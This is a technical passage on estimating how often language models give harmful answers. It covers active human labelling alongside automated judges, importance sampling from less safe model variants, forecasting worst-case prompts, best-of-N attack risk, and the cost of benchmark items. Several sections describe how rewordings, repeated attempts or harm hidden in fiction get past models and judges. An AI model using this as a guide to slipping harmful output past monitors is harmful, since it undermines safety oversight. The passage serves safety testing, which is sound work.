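The cost of running the model can matter too. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses $5 as an illustrative price for a human judgment, and *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of continuous testing, prices a call to its stronger automatic judge at $0.00156. At those prices, the formula gives a labelling rate of 0.9%, with about 14,700 answers and 129 labels costing $670. Keeping to 3,000 answers and 150 labels would cost $755. But at Claude Fable 5.2's price of 1.7 cents per answer, generating the extra 11,700 answers would cost about $200, more than they save. A tester should therefore add the cost of running the model to *c_g* before using the formula.

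*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) gives a convenient check for a related method. At the best split, the share of the variance that comes from the human correction equals the share of the budget spent on human labels. In the 5% example, both are five sixths. The paper's experiments used GPT-5 in place of people and a judge about 16 times cheaper. With GPT-5 labels on 5% of answers, which is too few by the paper's own rule, the method ranked systems with 94% accuracy at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. At those prices, buying new labels for every system would cut the cost only about ninefold, so the fourteenfold saving probably depends on sharing labels between systems.

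### The same formula at a 1% harm rate

The example judge from the last section catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. At a harm rate of 1%, it disagrees with people on 2.1% of answers, so MSE is 0.021, while Var is only 0.0099. The condition therefore fails, and the best policy is to have people label every answer and not pay for the judge's verdicts.

The problem, as with plain PPI, is that every flag counts as a full harmful answer, although only 31% of flags are right. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore calibrate their cheap raters first, turning each score into a probability that matches the expensive ratings. For the example judge, a flag would count as 0.31 of a harmful answer and an unflagged answer as 0.001. This lowers MSE to 0.0072, below the variance. If a verdict costs a hundredth as much as a label, people should then label 16% of answers, and the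 total cost falls by 18%. Even free verdicts couldn't save more than the 27% from the last section, as long as the tester picks the answers to label at random.

### Choosing which answers people see

Random labelling wastes most of its labels when the model is safe. Of 1,000 randomly chosen answers, the example judge would leave 971 unflagged, and on average only one of those would be harmful. With active labelling, people label more of the answers on which the judge is likely to be wrong.

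Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, proved that the best probability π of labelling an answer *x* is proportional to √*u*(*x*), where *u*(*x*) is the judge's expected squared error on answers like *x*. This is because each answer adds *u*/π to the variance and π to the cost, and the sum of these terms is smallest when π is proportional to √*u*. Angelopoulos and colleagues capped π at 1, since a probability can't be higher, and derived the overall labelling rate from the prices. The estimator still divides each correction by that answer's π, so it remains correct on average even though people see an unrepresentative sample.

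If the only information about an answer is whether the judge flagged it, the rule becomes a much older one from survey sampling. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026), which extends it to several judges with different prices, traces it to Neyman in 1934. The tester gives each group a number of labels proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. For the example judge, with many more answers than labels, the calculation is:

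| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all answers | 2.88% | 97.12% |
| Chance that an answer is harmful | 31.25% | 0.103% |
| Standard deviation of the human labels | 0.4635 | 0.0321 |
| Share × standard deviation | 0.0133 | 0.0311 |

With *n*₁ labels on flagged answers and *n*₂ on the rest, the variance of the estimated harm rate is 0.0133²/*n*₁ + 0.0311²/*n*₂. For a total of *n* labels, the variance is smallest when 30% go to flagged answers, where it equals (0.0133 + 0.0311)²/*n*, or 0.00198/*n*. Having people label random answers without a judge gives a variance of 0.0099/*n*, so the best split needs a fifth as many labels for the same variance.

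| Share of labels on flagged answers | Labels that match 1,000 random ones without a judge |
|---|---|
| 2.9% (random choice, judge at its best weight) | 730 |
| 10% | 290 |
| 30% (the best split) | 200 |
| 50% | 230 |
| 90% | 1,000 |

A tester who doesn't know the judge's error rates could divide the labels equally and lose little. Teams whose reviewers look mostly at flagged answers (last row) learn a lot about wrong flags, but so little about missed harms that they get almost no benefit from the judge.

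This fivefold saving is consistent with the twofold limit of Dorner and colleagues, which applies only when the tester draws the labelled answers at random. Under active labelling, a flagged answer is about 14 times as likely to get a label as an unflagged one, and the rare harmful answers are concentrated among the flagged ones.

Choosing the best split also changes which judge is best. Under random labelling, wrong flags did more damage than missed harms. A much stricter judge that catches 99% of harmful answers but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones would save only 8% of the labels if they were assigned at random. With the best split, it would need 17% as many labels as random choice without a judge, slightly fewer than the original judge needs. This is because people can easily clear a wrong flag but can hardly ever find a missed harm.

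### A smaller variance is not yet a safe upper limit

The fivefold reduction in labels applies to the typical error of the estimate, so 200 labels don't necessarily support as strong a safety claim as 1,000.

The best split of 200 labels assigns 140 to unflagged answers. About 87% of the time, none of those 140 answers is harmful, so the group's measured variance is zero and the usual interval is calculated as if the judge missed nothing. The zero-failure bound better reflects the uncertainty: up to 2.1% of unflagged answers could be harmful. After adding the harm among flagged answers, the tester can't rule out a total rate of about 3%. By comparison, finding ten harmful answers after labeling 1,000 randomly chosen answers would put the upper limit at about 1.7%.

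With 1,000 labels split in the same way, finding no harm in 700 unflagged answers lowers the limit on missed harm to 0.43% and the limit on total harm to about 1.4%. This is still better than random labelling, but by much less than a factor of five. For a developer who wants to show that harm is rare, the number of unflagged answers people check matters most.

### Results on real data

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both random and active labelling on four datasets, and on two more in an appendix. None of these datasets concerned safety.

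The largest savings came from Chatbot Arena, where the researchers estimated how often GPT-4 gave a better answer than Claude 2.1. The expensive rater was also a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, with ten verdicts combined by majority vote. The cheap rater was a small Gemma model trained on comparisons between other models, which were also used to set the labelling rule. Active labelling reached a typical error of 5 points at about 40% of the cost of using the expensive rater alone. That is a modest target, since at most 100 expensive ratings would reach it. The savings were larger when the estimate had to be more precise.

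Most of this gain came from combining the raters at a sensible rate. On the full Chatbot Arena data, and on a question-answering test with human labels, active choice was only slightly better than random choice at the best rate. Active choice helped more when the researchers kept only the quarter of comparisons on which Gemma was most certain and the quarter on which it was least certain. On summaries in the Seahorse dataset, the cheap rater was poor throughout and neither method gained much. A version of the active rule that knew the judge's true errors often did far better than the real one, so the real rule was limited by how well it predicted where the judge would be wrong.

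*Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar difficulty with using a model's own confidence to choose which answers to check. The study compared seven sampling methods on DistilBERT, a small model that classified reviews as positive or negative. On 50,000 film reviews, 200 checks aimed at low-confidence answers found about 79 errors, while 200 random checks found about 22. Yet random sampling was among the best methods for estimating the model's accuracy. Targeted checks are good for collecting failures for developers to fix, but finding more failures doesn't necessarily make the estimated failure rate more precise.

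### The cold start

To choose well which answers to label, the tester needs to know how often the judge errs and on which answers, but learning this also requires labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. When they had no related data, they bought expensive ratings for the first 200 answers, used them to calibrate the cheap rater and set the labelling rates, and included them in the final estimate. The improvement was consistent but smaller than with settings from related data.

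Starting with 200 labels works poorly when harm is rare. At a harm rate of 1%, the example judge would flag about six of the 200 answers, leaving the tester only those six to estimate how often a flag is correct. The sample also has an 82% chance of containing no harmful answers that the judge missed. In that case, the tester would estimate the judge's error on unflagged answers as zero, and the square-root rule would assign no further labels to them.

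Results from the previous release are a better starting point. Using them is less risky here than in the Rogan-Gladen correction, where old error rates can bias the new estimate, because here they only determine which answers people label. As long as every answer has a known, positive chance of being labeled, outdated results make the estimate noisier but leave it correct on average.

### When the judge is confidently wrong

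A judge may never flag a kind of harm because its instructions or training data didn't include it. Suppose a new model hides dangerous instructions inside fiction in 100 of 50,000 answers (0.2%), and the judge rates all 100 as almost certainly safe. An active rule that relies on those ratings might give each of the 100 answers a one-in-10,000 chance of a human label.

About 99% of the time, people will then see none of the 100, and the tester will report a narrow interval that leaves out the new harm. About 1% of the time they will see one, which the estimator will count as 10,000 harmful answers, raising the estimated harm rate by 20 percentage points. The average over all these outcomes is exactly right, but any single run will either miss the new harm or greatly overstate it.

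Underestimating the judge's error therefore does much more damage than overestimating it. An overestimate on some answers wastes a few labels, while an underestimate can make the variance enormous because of the division by π. Zrnic and Candès guard against this by mixing the active rule with random labelling, in equal parts by default when they have no earlier data to tune the mixture. With 1,000 labels for the 50,000 answers, half of them random, every answer has at least a 1% chance of a label, and the chance that people see at least one of the 100 hidden harms rises from 1% to 63%. Fully random labelling would raise it to 87% but leave no labels for the active rule.

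In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) use data to choose the mixture of active and random labelling. They estimate the predictor's errors on an initial labelled sample, assume those estimates may be off by up to a set amount, and pick the mixture with the lowest worst-case variance. In a survey about a presidential candidate, purely active labelling was much noisier than random labelling when the initial sample was small. It also often gave wide intervals when GPT-4o's stated confidence determined which texts people labelled, in tasks that included estimating how many news headlines contained misinformation. The mixture was essentially never worse than either pure method. However, its protection depends on how large an error the tester allows for, and if the initial sample contains no examples of the new harm, the tester cannot tell from it that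 the allowance should be larger.

People have to keep labelling some randomly chosen items for as long as the test runs. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied leaderboards on which people choose between two models' answers. They proved that if the chance of asking people about some pair of models shrinks to zero, no well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can keep improving at the usual square-root rate unless the judge predicts human choices perfectly. A good judge still helped, and in simulations their method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision.

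*Who Drifted* uses such a minimum to detect changes. A cheap judge marks every answer, and a stronger judge checks a small random share. When these checks provide enough evidence that something has changed in one category of answers, the share checked in that category rises towards 100%. The cheap judge's uncertainty does not raise the share, because a judge that can't recognise a new harm won't become less certain when it appears.

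## Estimating harms too rare to appear in the test

Well-placed human labels help only if the model gives some harmful answers during the test. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 answers, a test of 1,000 answers will contain no case of it about 99% of the time. Testers can still estimate some rates this low, but the right method depends on why the harm is rare.

### Rare answers and rare prompts

A harm can be rare because the model nearly always answers safely, whatever the prompt, or because users rarely send the prompts it answers harmfully. Suppose models D and E each give one harmful answer per 100,000 messages. Model D has the same chance of answering harmfully on every message. Model E always answers one kind of message harmfully, and that kind makes up one message in 100,000.

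A tester who sends 1,000 random messages once each will probably see no harmful answers from either model. Sending each message 1,000 times would expose model D, which would give about ten harmful answers in the million responses. Model E would still have a 99% chance of giving none, because repeats can only reveal harm on messages already in the sample.

The two models differ in their query risks *r*(*x*), the chance of a harmful answer to each prompt *x*. Every query risk is 0.001% for model D and either 0 or 100% for model E. Both models have the same harm rate, which is the average query risk.

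### Asking 10,000 times

Many query risks are small but not zero. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues from the first section, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 1.6% of harmful requests when it answered each once, and to 74% when it answered each 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 answers per request.

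After *k* answers, the expected share of requests with at least one harmful answer is the average of 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ over requests, where *r* is a request's query risk, the chance that a single answer to it is harmful. A request with a query risk of only 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. The 74% therefore does not mean that Llama is dangerous on three quarters of requests in ordinary use.

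Judge errors could inflate the share in the same way. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, a safe model would appear to give at least one harmful answer to 63% of requests. The same judge flagged at least one of Olmo's answers for only 17.9% of requests, so if its wrong flags fell evenly across requests, it wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's answers. It may err more often on Llama's answers.

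This brute-force approach takes 3.1 million answers per model. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, generating them would cost about $53,000.

### Drawing answers from a less safe model

Importance sampling can estimate a small query risk with far fewer answers. The tester draws the answers from a less safe variant of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and then corrects for the difference. Let *P*(*a*) be the probability that the tested model gives answer *a* to the prompt, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the variant does. Write *h*(*a*) = 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is safe. Then

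*r* = Σ *P*(*a*) *h*(*a*) = Σ *Q*(*a*) × ( *P*(*a*)/*Q*(*a*) ) × *h*(*a*)

where the sums run over all possible answers. Multiplying and dividing by *Q*(*a*) changes nothing, but it turns the query risk into an average over answers from the variant. With *n* answers from the variant, the estimate is

*r̂* = (1/*n*) × Σ *w*(*a*) *h*(*a*), where *w*(*a*) = *P*(*a*)/*Q*(*a*)

The ratio *w* is the answer's weight. If the tested model gives a certain harmful answer once in 50,000 attempts and the variant gives it once in 50, each appearance in the variant's output counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer.

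In an ideal case, the tested model is harmful once in 10,000 answers, the variant is harmful 10% of the time, and the variant makes every harmful answer 1,000 times as likely. Every harmful answer then has a weight of 0.001. A sample of 500 answers from the variant will contain about 50 harmful ones, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

Because the weights are equal, the only source of error is the number of harmful answers in the sample. If *s* is the share of the variant's answers that are harmful, the relative error is

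√( (1 − *s*) / (*s* × *n*) )

With *s* = 0.1 and *n* = 500, the relative error is 13%. Plain sampling from the tested model has *s* = 0.0001, so with the same *n* its error is about 450%. It would find no harmful answer 95% of the time, and it would need about 556,000 answers to reach 13% error. In the ideal case, importance sampling cuts the number of answers needed by a factor of about 1,100.

### Why real savings are smaller

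Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than brute-force sampling. Its estimates from 500 to 1,000 answers per request generally agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000. They also estimated how often two models flattered users or made up facts in answer to leading questions, and the method's advantage over plain sampling was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

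A formula in Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, explains most of the gap between 1,100 and 20. When the weights differ, the squared relative error becomes

( (1 − *s*) + *D* ) / ( *s* × *n* )

where *D* is the variance of the weights among the variant's harmful answers, divided by their squared average. In the ideal case, *D* is 0. A saving of 20 times in the same example would correspond to a *D* of about 49, which means that the weights have a standard deviation seven times their average.

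Weights vary this much because each is a product of ratios, one for every token in the answer. If the tested model gives each of 300 tokens a probability 1% higher than the variant does, the weight is about 20, and if each probability is 1% lower, the weight is about 0.05. A useful check is the effective number of harmful answers, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², with both sums over the harmful answers in the sample. Fifty answers with equal weights count as 50, but if one weight grows to equal the other 49 combined, they count as only about four.

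The brute-force benchmark used by Angell and colleagues is also too noisy to confirm high precision for the rarest harms. When a query's risk is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 plain answers contains one harmful answer on average, so the brute-force estimate has a relative error of 100%. They acknowledge that it is less reliable for very low risks. They also left out requests for which the sample contained no harmful answers. A request with a true risk of 1 in 100,000 therefore stays in the comparison only about 10% of the time, and its brute-force estimate is then at least ten times too high.

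Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing events whose probabilities they could work out independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens. For events rarer than one in ten million, their version of importance sampling was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the work of preparing the variant. Large gains are easier to achieve for very rare events because plain sampling is so inefficient at estimating them. With 128 answers per estimate, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to tell whether a new release has halved a risk. The study used small models and did not estimate the probability of harms.

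*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) retested the method of Angell and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 answers for each of three categories of harmful request. The estimated rates, averaged over five runs, were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. Plain sampling would probably have been more accurate. The true rates were around 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, and at those rates the average of five plain samples of the same size is typically off by 9%, 7% and 28%.

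This is weak evidence against the method, because the variant in the retest was hardly less safe than the original. In the 2.6% category, only 2.3% of its answers were harmful. A variant that doesn't make harm more common adds noisy weights without any benefit, so a tester should check its harm rate before trusting the estimate.

### What the weights can hide

The correction is valid only if the variant can give every harmful answer that the tested model can give, a condition called shared support. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing some of the original model's probabilities into the variant's. But an answer that the variant is extremely unlikely to give causes nearly as much trouble as one it can't give at all.

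Suppose a model can respond harmfully to a prompt either with direct instructions or with a story that contains them, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The variant gives direct instructions 10% of the time but tells the story only once in a million answers. A sample of 500 answers will miss the story 99.95% of the time. The estimate will then be about 5 in 100,000, half the true risk, with a 95% interval of roughly 3.7 to 6.3 in 100,000. In the remaining 0.05% of samples, one story with a weight of 50 will raise the estimate to 10%. The average over all samples is right, as it was for active labelling with tiny labelling probabilities, but almost every individual estimate is too low. As Yang and colleagues point out, one cannot tell from the observed weights whether the sample has missed other kinds of harmful answer.

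Changing the definition of harm can create the same gap. Liu and colleagues used a task in which a very small model writes stories that may turn toxic. They lowered the threshold for toxicity, which made toxic stories about 6.6 times as common, and then reused answers. The estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was off by 3% under the old threshold and 58% too low under the new one.

Liu and colleagues propose drawing every token from the original model instead. Their program pauses at intervals, copies the unfinished stories that look most likely to turn toxic, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights to match. Its estimates were off by 1% to 14% after the same change, depending on how the program scored the unfinished stories. But it saved much less. On another story prompt, where the true rate was about 1 in 80,000, its best version was only about twice as efficient as plain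 sampling.

Under importance sampling, wrongly flagging a single harmless answer can greatly inflate the estimated rate of harm. In the ideal case above, a harmful answer has a weight of 0.001, while a plain refusal has a weight of about 1.1 because the variant refuses slightly less often than the tested model. One wrongly flagged refusal counts as much as 1,100 harmful answers. Among 500 answers, it would raise the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to about 23 in 10,000. A person should read the flagged answers with the largest weights before anyone reports the result.

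The tester also needs the probability of each answer under both models, and building the variant requires access to the model's internals. Developers have both, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack. Angell and colleagues studied only single questions to models that answer without reasoning first. They describe how to extend the method to reasoning models and longer conversations, but each weight would then be a product over many more tokens.

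### When the prompt is the rare part

Importance sampling also works for rare prompts if the tester knows how common they are. One example is the calculation in the first section, which multiplied model A's harm rate on hard prompts by the share of such prompts among real messages. That share is the weight, and any percentage error in it causes the same percentage error in the estimated harm rate.

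Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied a simplified version of the problem in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Their models always choose the most likely next token, so the randomness comes only from the prompt. The rare event is that a random prompt leads to one particular token, with probabilities ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling over prompts often failed to find any prompt that produced them, so it estimated their probability as zero.

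Researchers have tried a method called multilevel splitting, which breaks one tiny probability into a chain of larger ones. One in a million, for example, becomes six successive steps of one in ten. At each step, the program keeps the cases closest to the event and generates new ones like them, so it needs a score for how close each case is. In their version, the cases are patterns of activity inside the model rather than written prompts, and the estimate depends on how well a fitted distribution describes those patterns. The method often beat the best earlier one when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, an earlier method that tends to overestimate could do better. All the models tested had at most four layers, so it is unclear how much of this holds for large ones.

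*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies a similar chain of steps to 12 full-sized models, including two frontier models, to estimate how often a prompt makes a model use an extreme amount of computing resources. It also notes that OpenAI's replay of real conversations becomes less informative as events get rarer. But its own prompts come from a mathematical construction, so its probabilities apply to those prompts, not to the ones users send.

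### Forecasting the worst prompt

A tester often can't say which prompts are dangerous or how common they are. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the highest query risk among tens of thousands of prompts from the query risks of a few hundred. They borrowed from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a flood that comes once in a century. The method has five steps:

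1. The tester estimates the query risk *r* of each of *m* test prompts.
2. They convert each risk to a score, −log(−log *r*), which spreads out the small values.
3. They take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. About one prompt in *m* scores as high as the top one, and about ten in *m* score as high as the tenth.
4. They fit a straight line to the ten points, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of its rarity on the other.
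5. They extend the line to a rarity of one in *n*, where *n* is the number of prompts in real use, and convert the score back to a risk.

A straight line on these axes has a simple meaning. If the risk is 10 to the power −*c*, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies *c* by the same fraction. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has a risk of at least 0.1% (*c* = 3) and one in 1,000 has a risk of at least 1% (*c* = 2). The fraction is then two thirds, and the line gives:

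| Number of prompts | *c* | Forecast for the highest query risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 2 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.89 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.59 | 26% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method with questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used a model to generate 100,000 prompts per topic. For each of four Anthropic models, they made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and compared the forecasts with the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save runs, they measured risk as the probability that the tested model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which a program can calculate without sampling answers. This measure misses harmful answers that are worded differently.

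The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), versus 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

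A smaller experiment sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and forecast the highest risk among at most 10,000 prompts. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Using the highest risk in the test as the forecast gave an average error of 0.47 orders of magnitude. In some prompt sets, no query risk exceeded 50% in the test, but at least one did among the new prompts. The forecast correctly predicted this in 75% of these cases.

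Sampling the answers is the main cost. One hundred answers to each of 1,000 prompts would cost about $1,700 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices. A very safe model might give harmful answers to fewer than ten of the prompts, which would leave too few scores to fit. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a cheaper way to measure small risks, and Angell and colleagues later used it.

Jones and colleagues name several weaknesses. The forecast uses only ten points, so it depends on which prompts happened to be in the test, and the test may be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the line holds. The largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, far fewer than the billions of messages a service might receive in a day. The test prompts and the new ones also came from the same source in every experiment, so the results don't show how well the method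 would work if users changed what they asked.

### New wordings of old requests

Angell and colleagues found that the risk of a harmful answer can depend heavily on how a request is worded. They had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the tested model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated risk of one request rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% in its most harmful rewording. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such jumps, so they also checked 100 requests with plain sampling. In 100 answers to each prompt, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings.

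They then used the estimated risks of 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst case among the other 70%. If *F*(*τ*) is the share of prompts whose query risk is at most *τ*, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts has a higher risk is

1 − *F*(*τ*)ⁿ

If 1% of the test prompts have a risk above 10%, for example, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will too. The predictions were close to the results at several thresholds.

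The task was easier, though, because the team divided the rewordings at random. The 30% contained seven or eight of the 25 versions of a typical request, and the chance that it contained none of a given request's versions was about 1 in 7,500. The experiment therefore tested new wordings of known requests rather than new requests. Keeping all versions of a request on the same side of the split would have been a harder test. The prediction also used only the observed shares, without a fitted line, so if no test prompt has a risk above *τ*, *F*(*τ*) is 1 and the predicted chance is zero for any number of new prompts.

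### Predicting the effect of more attempts

The rising share of requests with at least one harmful answer can also be forecast from a smaller number of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chance of harm per attempt varies across requests according to a Beta(*α*, *β*) distribution, the same family that served as a prior for harm rates. This distribution describes the between-prompt variation from the section on repeated answers. The chance that a request draws no harm in *N* attempts is the average of (1 − *r*)ᴺ over the distribution, which for large *N* is approximately

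*C* × *N*^(−*α*)

where *C* depends on *α* and *β*. The tester estimates *α* from the number of harmful answers to each request in *n* attempts. If *S*(*n*) is the share of requests with at least one harmful answer after *n* attempts, the forecast is

*S*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *S*(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

Suppose 40% of requests have drawn harm after 100 attempts and *α* is 0.4. After 1,000 attempts, the forecast is 1 − 0.6 × 0.1^0.4, or 76%. Reaching 95% would take about 50,000 attempts. With an *α* of 0.8, it would take only about 2,200, so a larger *α* means that risk grows faster. (The paper's discussion has this the wrong way round at one point, but its formulas are clear.)

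On 159 HarmBench requests, the team used 100 attempts per request to predict the share that would produce a harmful answer within 1,000 attempts. The Beta forecast had an average error of 1.66 percentage points over 12 combinations of model, judge and prompting method. The usual shortcut, which puts each request's observed rate into 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ, was off by 12.04 points because it treats every request with no harmful answers in 100 attempts as perfectly safe. A request with a 0.5% risk per attempt would produce no harmful answers in 100 attempts 61% of the time. With 40 requests, the Beta forecast's average error was only 2.9 points.

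These are good results for a tenfold extrapolation, but the formula becomes less believable for larger ones. A Beta distribution cannot represent requests that a model would refuse every time, so the forecast share always approaches 100% eventually. But if a fifth of the requests have a query risk of exactly zero, the true share can never pass 80%. Feng and colleagues also warn that the fitted values may change with a different set of requests.

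### A kind of prompt that the sample lacks

All these forecasts assume that the test prompts resemble the prompts the model will receive later. Suppose the model in the table above also has a fault that makes it answer one kind of message harmfully every time, and that one message in 10,000 is of this kind. A test of 1,000 messages has a 90% chance of containing no messages of this kind. If it contains none, the ten highest scores will all come from other kinds of message, and the forecast for 100,000 messages will still be 13%, even though about ten of those messages will have a query risk of 100%. Fitting a better curve would not help, because the test contains no information about the fault.

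*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses this weakness in the method of Jones and colleagues and separates three sources of error. Chance differences in which prompts reach the top ten tend to make the forecast too high, which fits the finding that it was too low only 34% of the time. If the true curve bends, the straight line can be wrong in either direction. If the test is missing a kind of prompt, the forecast is too low.

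The forecast also failed on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all 11 models they tested. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast from 250 test prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for another 2,050. The two groups came from a random split of the same messages, so the method can fail even when users' behaviour stays the same.

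Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In an artificial game where a model must keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic messages, a gentler version of the training typically cut it by a factor of about 3. But the training only works on dangerous prompts in the training set, so it offers little protection against kinds of prompts that nobody has collected.

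Searching directly for harmful prompts can uncover an unknown kind of harm. Jones and colleagues note that such a search may also find prompts too unusual for any user to send, or miss the dangerous ones because it covers the wrong kinds of prompts. Even a successful search doesn't show how often users send the prompts it finds, so the tester still can't estimate a harm rate from them.

A tester who makes no assumption about unseen prompts can only use the zero-failure bound, applied to kinds of prompt instead of answers. If 1,000 messages drawn at random from real use contain no example of a dangerous kind, the tester can be 95% confident that the kind makes up less than about 0.3% of messages. Collecting 10,000 answers to each message instead of one doesn't lower this limit, and neither does importance sampling. To lower it, the tester needs more messages from real use. The alternative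 is to think of the dangerous kind in advance and write examples of it.

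## What human-written test items cost

When no existing test covers a kind of harm, someone has to write new items for it. Few benchmark papers report what this costs, and those that do include different expenses. Published figures for one human-written item range from about a dollar to several thousand dollars.

### What the published figures cover

The highest figure is about $3,900 per contract, for CUAD, the set of contracts from the first section. This is an estimate of what the labour was worth, and nobody paid it. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) arrived at a total of about $2 million by assuming at least four reviews of each of 9,283 pages, 5 to 10 minutes per review, and $500 an hour, which is what lawyers at large US firms charge, although students did the labelling. These review times imply 6 to 12 hours of work per contract, which would cost only $90 to $180 at $15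 an hour. Each contract supplies 41 questions, one for each kind of clause the students looked for, so the estimate comes to about $96 per question, although questions about the same contract form a cluster.

The $15 rate comes from *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal advice for laypeople in China. Sixteen students earned $7 an hour to draft 800 requests for advice, spending about six minutes on each request. Two people with master's degrees in law then read all 800 for $15 an hour, spending little more than a minute on each. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022), crowdworkers earned $2 for writing a question, and five others voted on it for $0.40 each.

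The closest example to a safety test is WMDP. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, report spending over $200,000 on its 3,668 multiple-choice questions, which cover biology, cybersecurity and chemistry knowledge that could help an attacker. Humanity's Last Exam used prizes instead of wages. According to Scale Labs, the 50 best questions won $5,000 each and the next 500 won $500 each.

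| Test | What the figure covers | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| *LexPilot* | Students' drafts and a quick expert check | $1.26 |
| *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* | Crowdworkers' writing and five votes | $4 |
| WMDP | Development by academics and consultants | $55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Prizes only, spread over 2,500 final questions | $200 |
| CUAD | Estimated value of lawyers' time | $96 per question, $3,900 per contract |

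Some other figures are guesses. *A2RBench* (2026) estimates that the puzzles in the ARC reasoning test cost $25 to $50 each and GSM8K's school mathematics problems $8 to $12 each, by multiplying an assumed writing time per item by an hourly rate. Neither ARC nor GSM8K has published its costs.

### From a first draft to a usable item

If a share *a* of drafts survives review, the cost of a usable item is

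(writing + review)/*a* + scoring rule + safe handling

Suppose an expert who earns $50 an hour takes an hour to write a draft, and two reviewers at the same rate take 20 minutes each. Each draft then costs $83. If half the drafts are accepted, the cost per accepted item is $167, and half an hour spent writing a scoring rule raises it to $192. The hour spent writing the accepted draft accounts for about a quarter of that total. The hourly rate is realistic, since *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) paid the writers of its questions about research papers at least $50 an hour.

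Discarded drafts can account for most of the cost. For Humanity's Last Exam, Scale AI reports more than 70,000 trial questions, of which 13,000 went to expert reviewers and 3,000 were kept. The final version has 2,500. If each trial question took only ten minutes to write, the writing took nearly 12,000 hours, or almost five hours per final question. The prizes covered little of that work, so a team that paid for every draft should expect to spend much more than $200 per final question.

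Many of those discards were questions that current models could answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) rejected such questions before any person reviewed them. *ELAIPBench* (2025), a test on AI research papers, returned a question to its writer if any of three models answered it correctly. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), business experts wrote 413 management problems, each with a checklist for a good answer. They had to revise each problem until Claude Haiku 4.5 met no more than 60% of the checklist on average, which took about 30 attempts.

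This kind of filter is risky in a safety test. Suppose a model has a 10% risk of answering each of 1,000 draft requests harmfully, and the team keeps only the 100 that drew a harmful answer. A new model with the same 10% risk will answer about 10 of them harmfully and will look much safer. The filter also changes the mix of requests in the test, so the result no longer estimates the harm rate over the requests the team set out to write.

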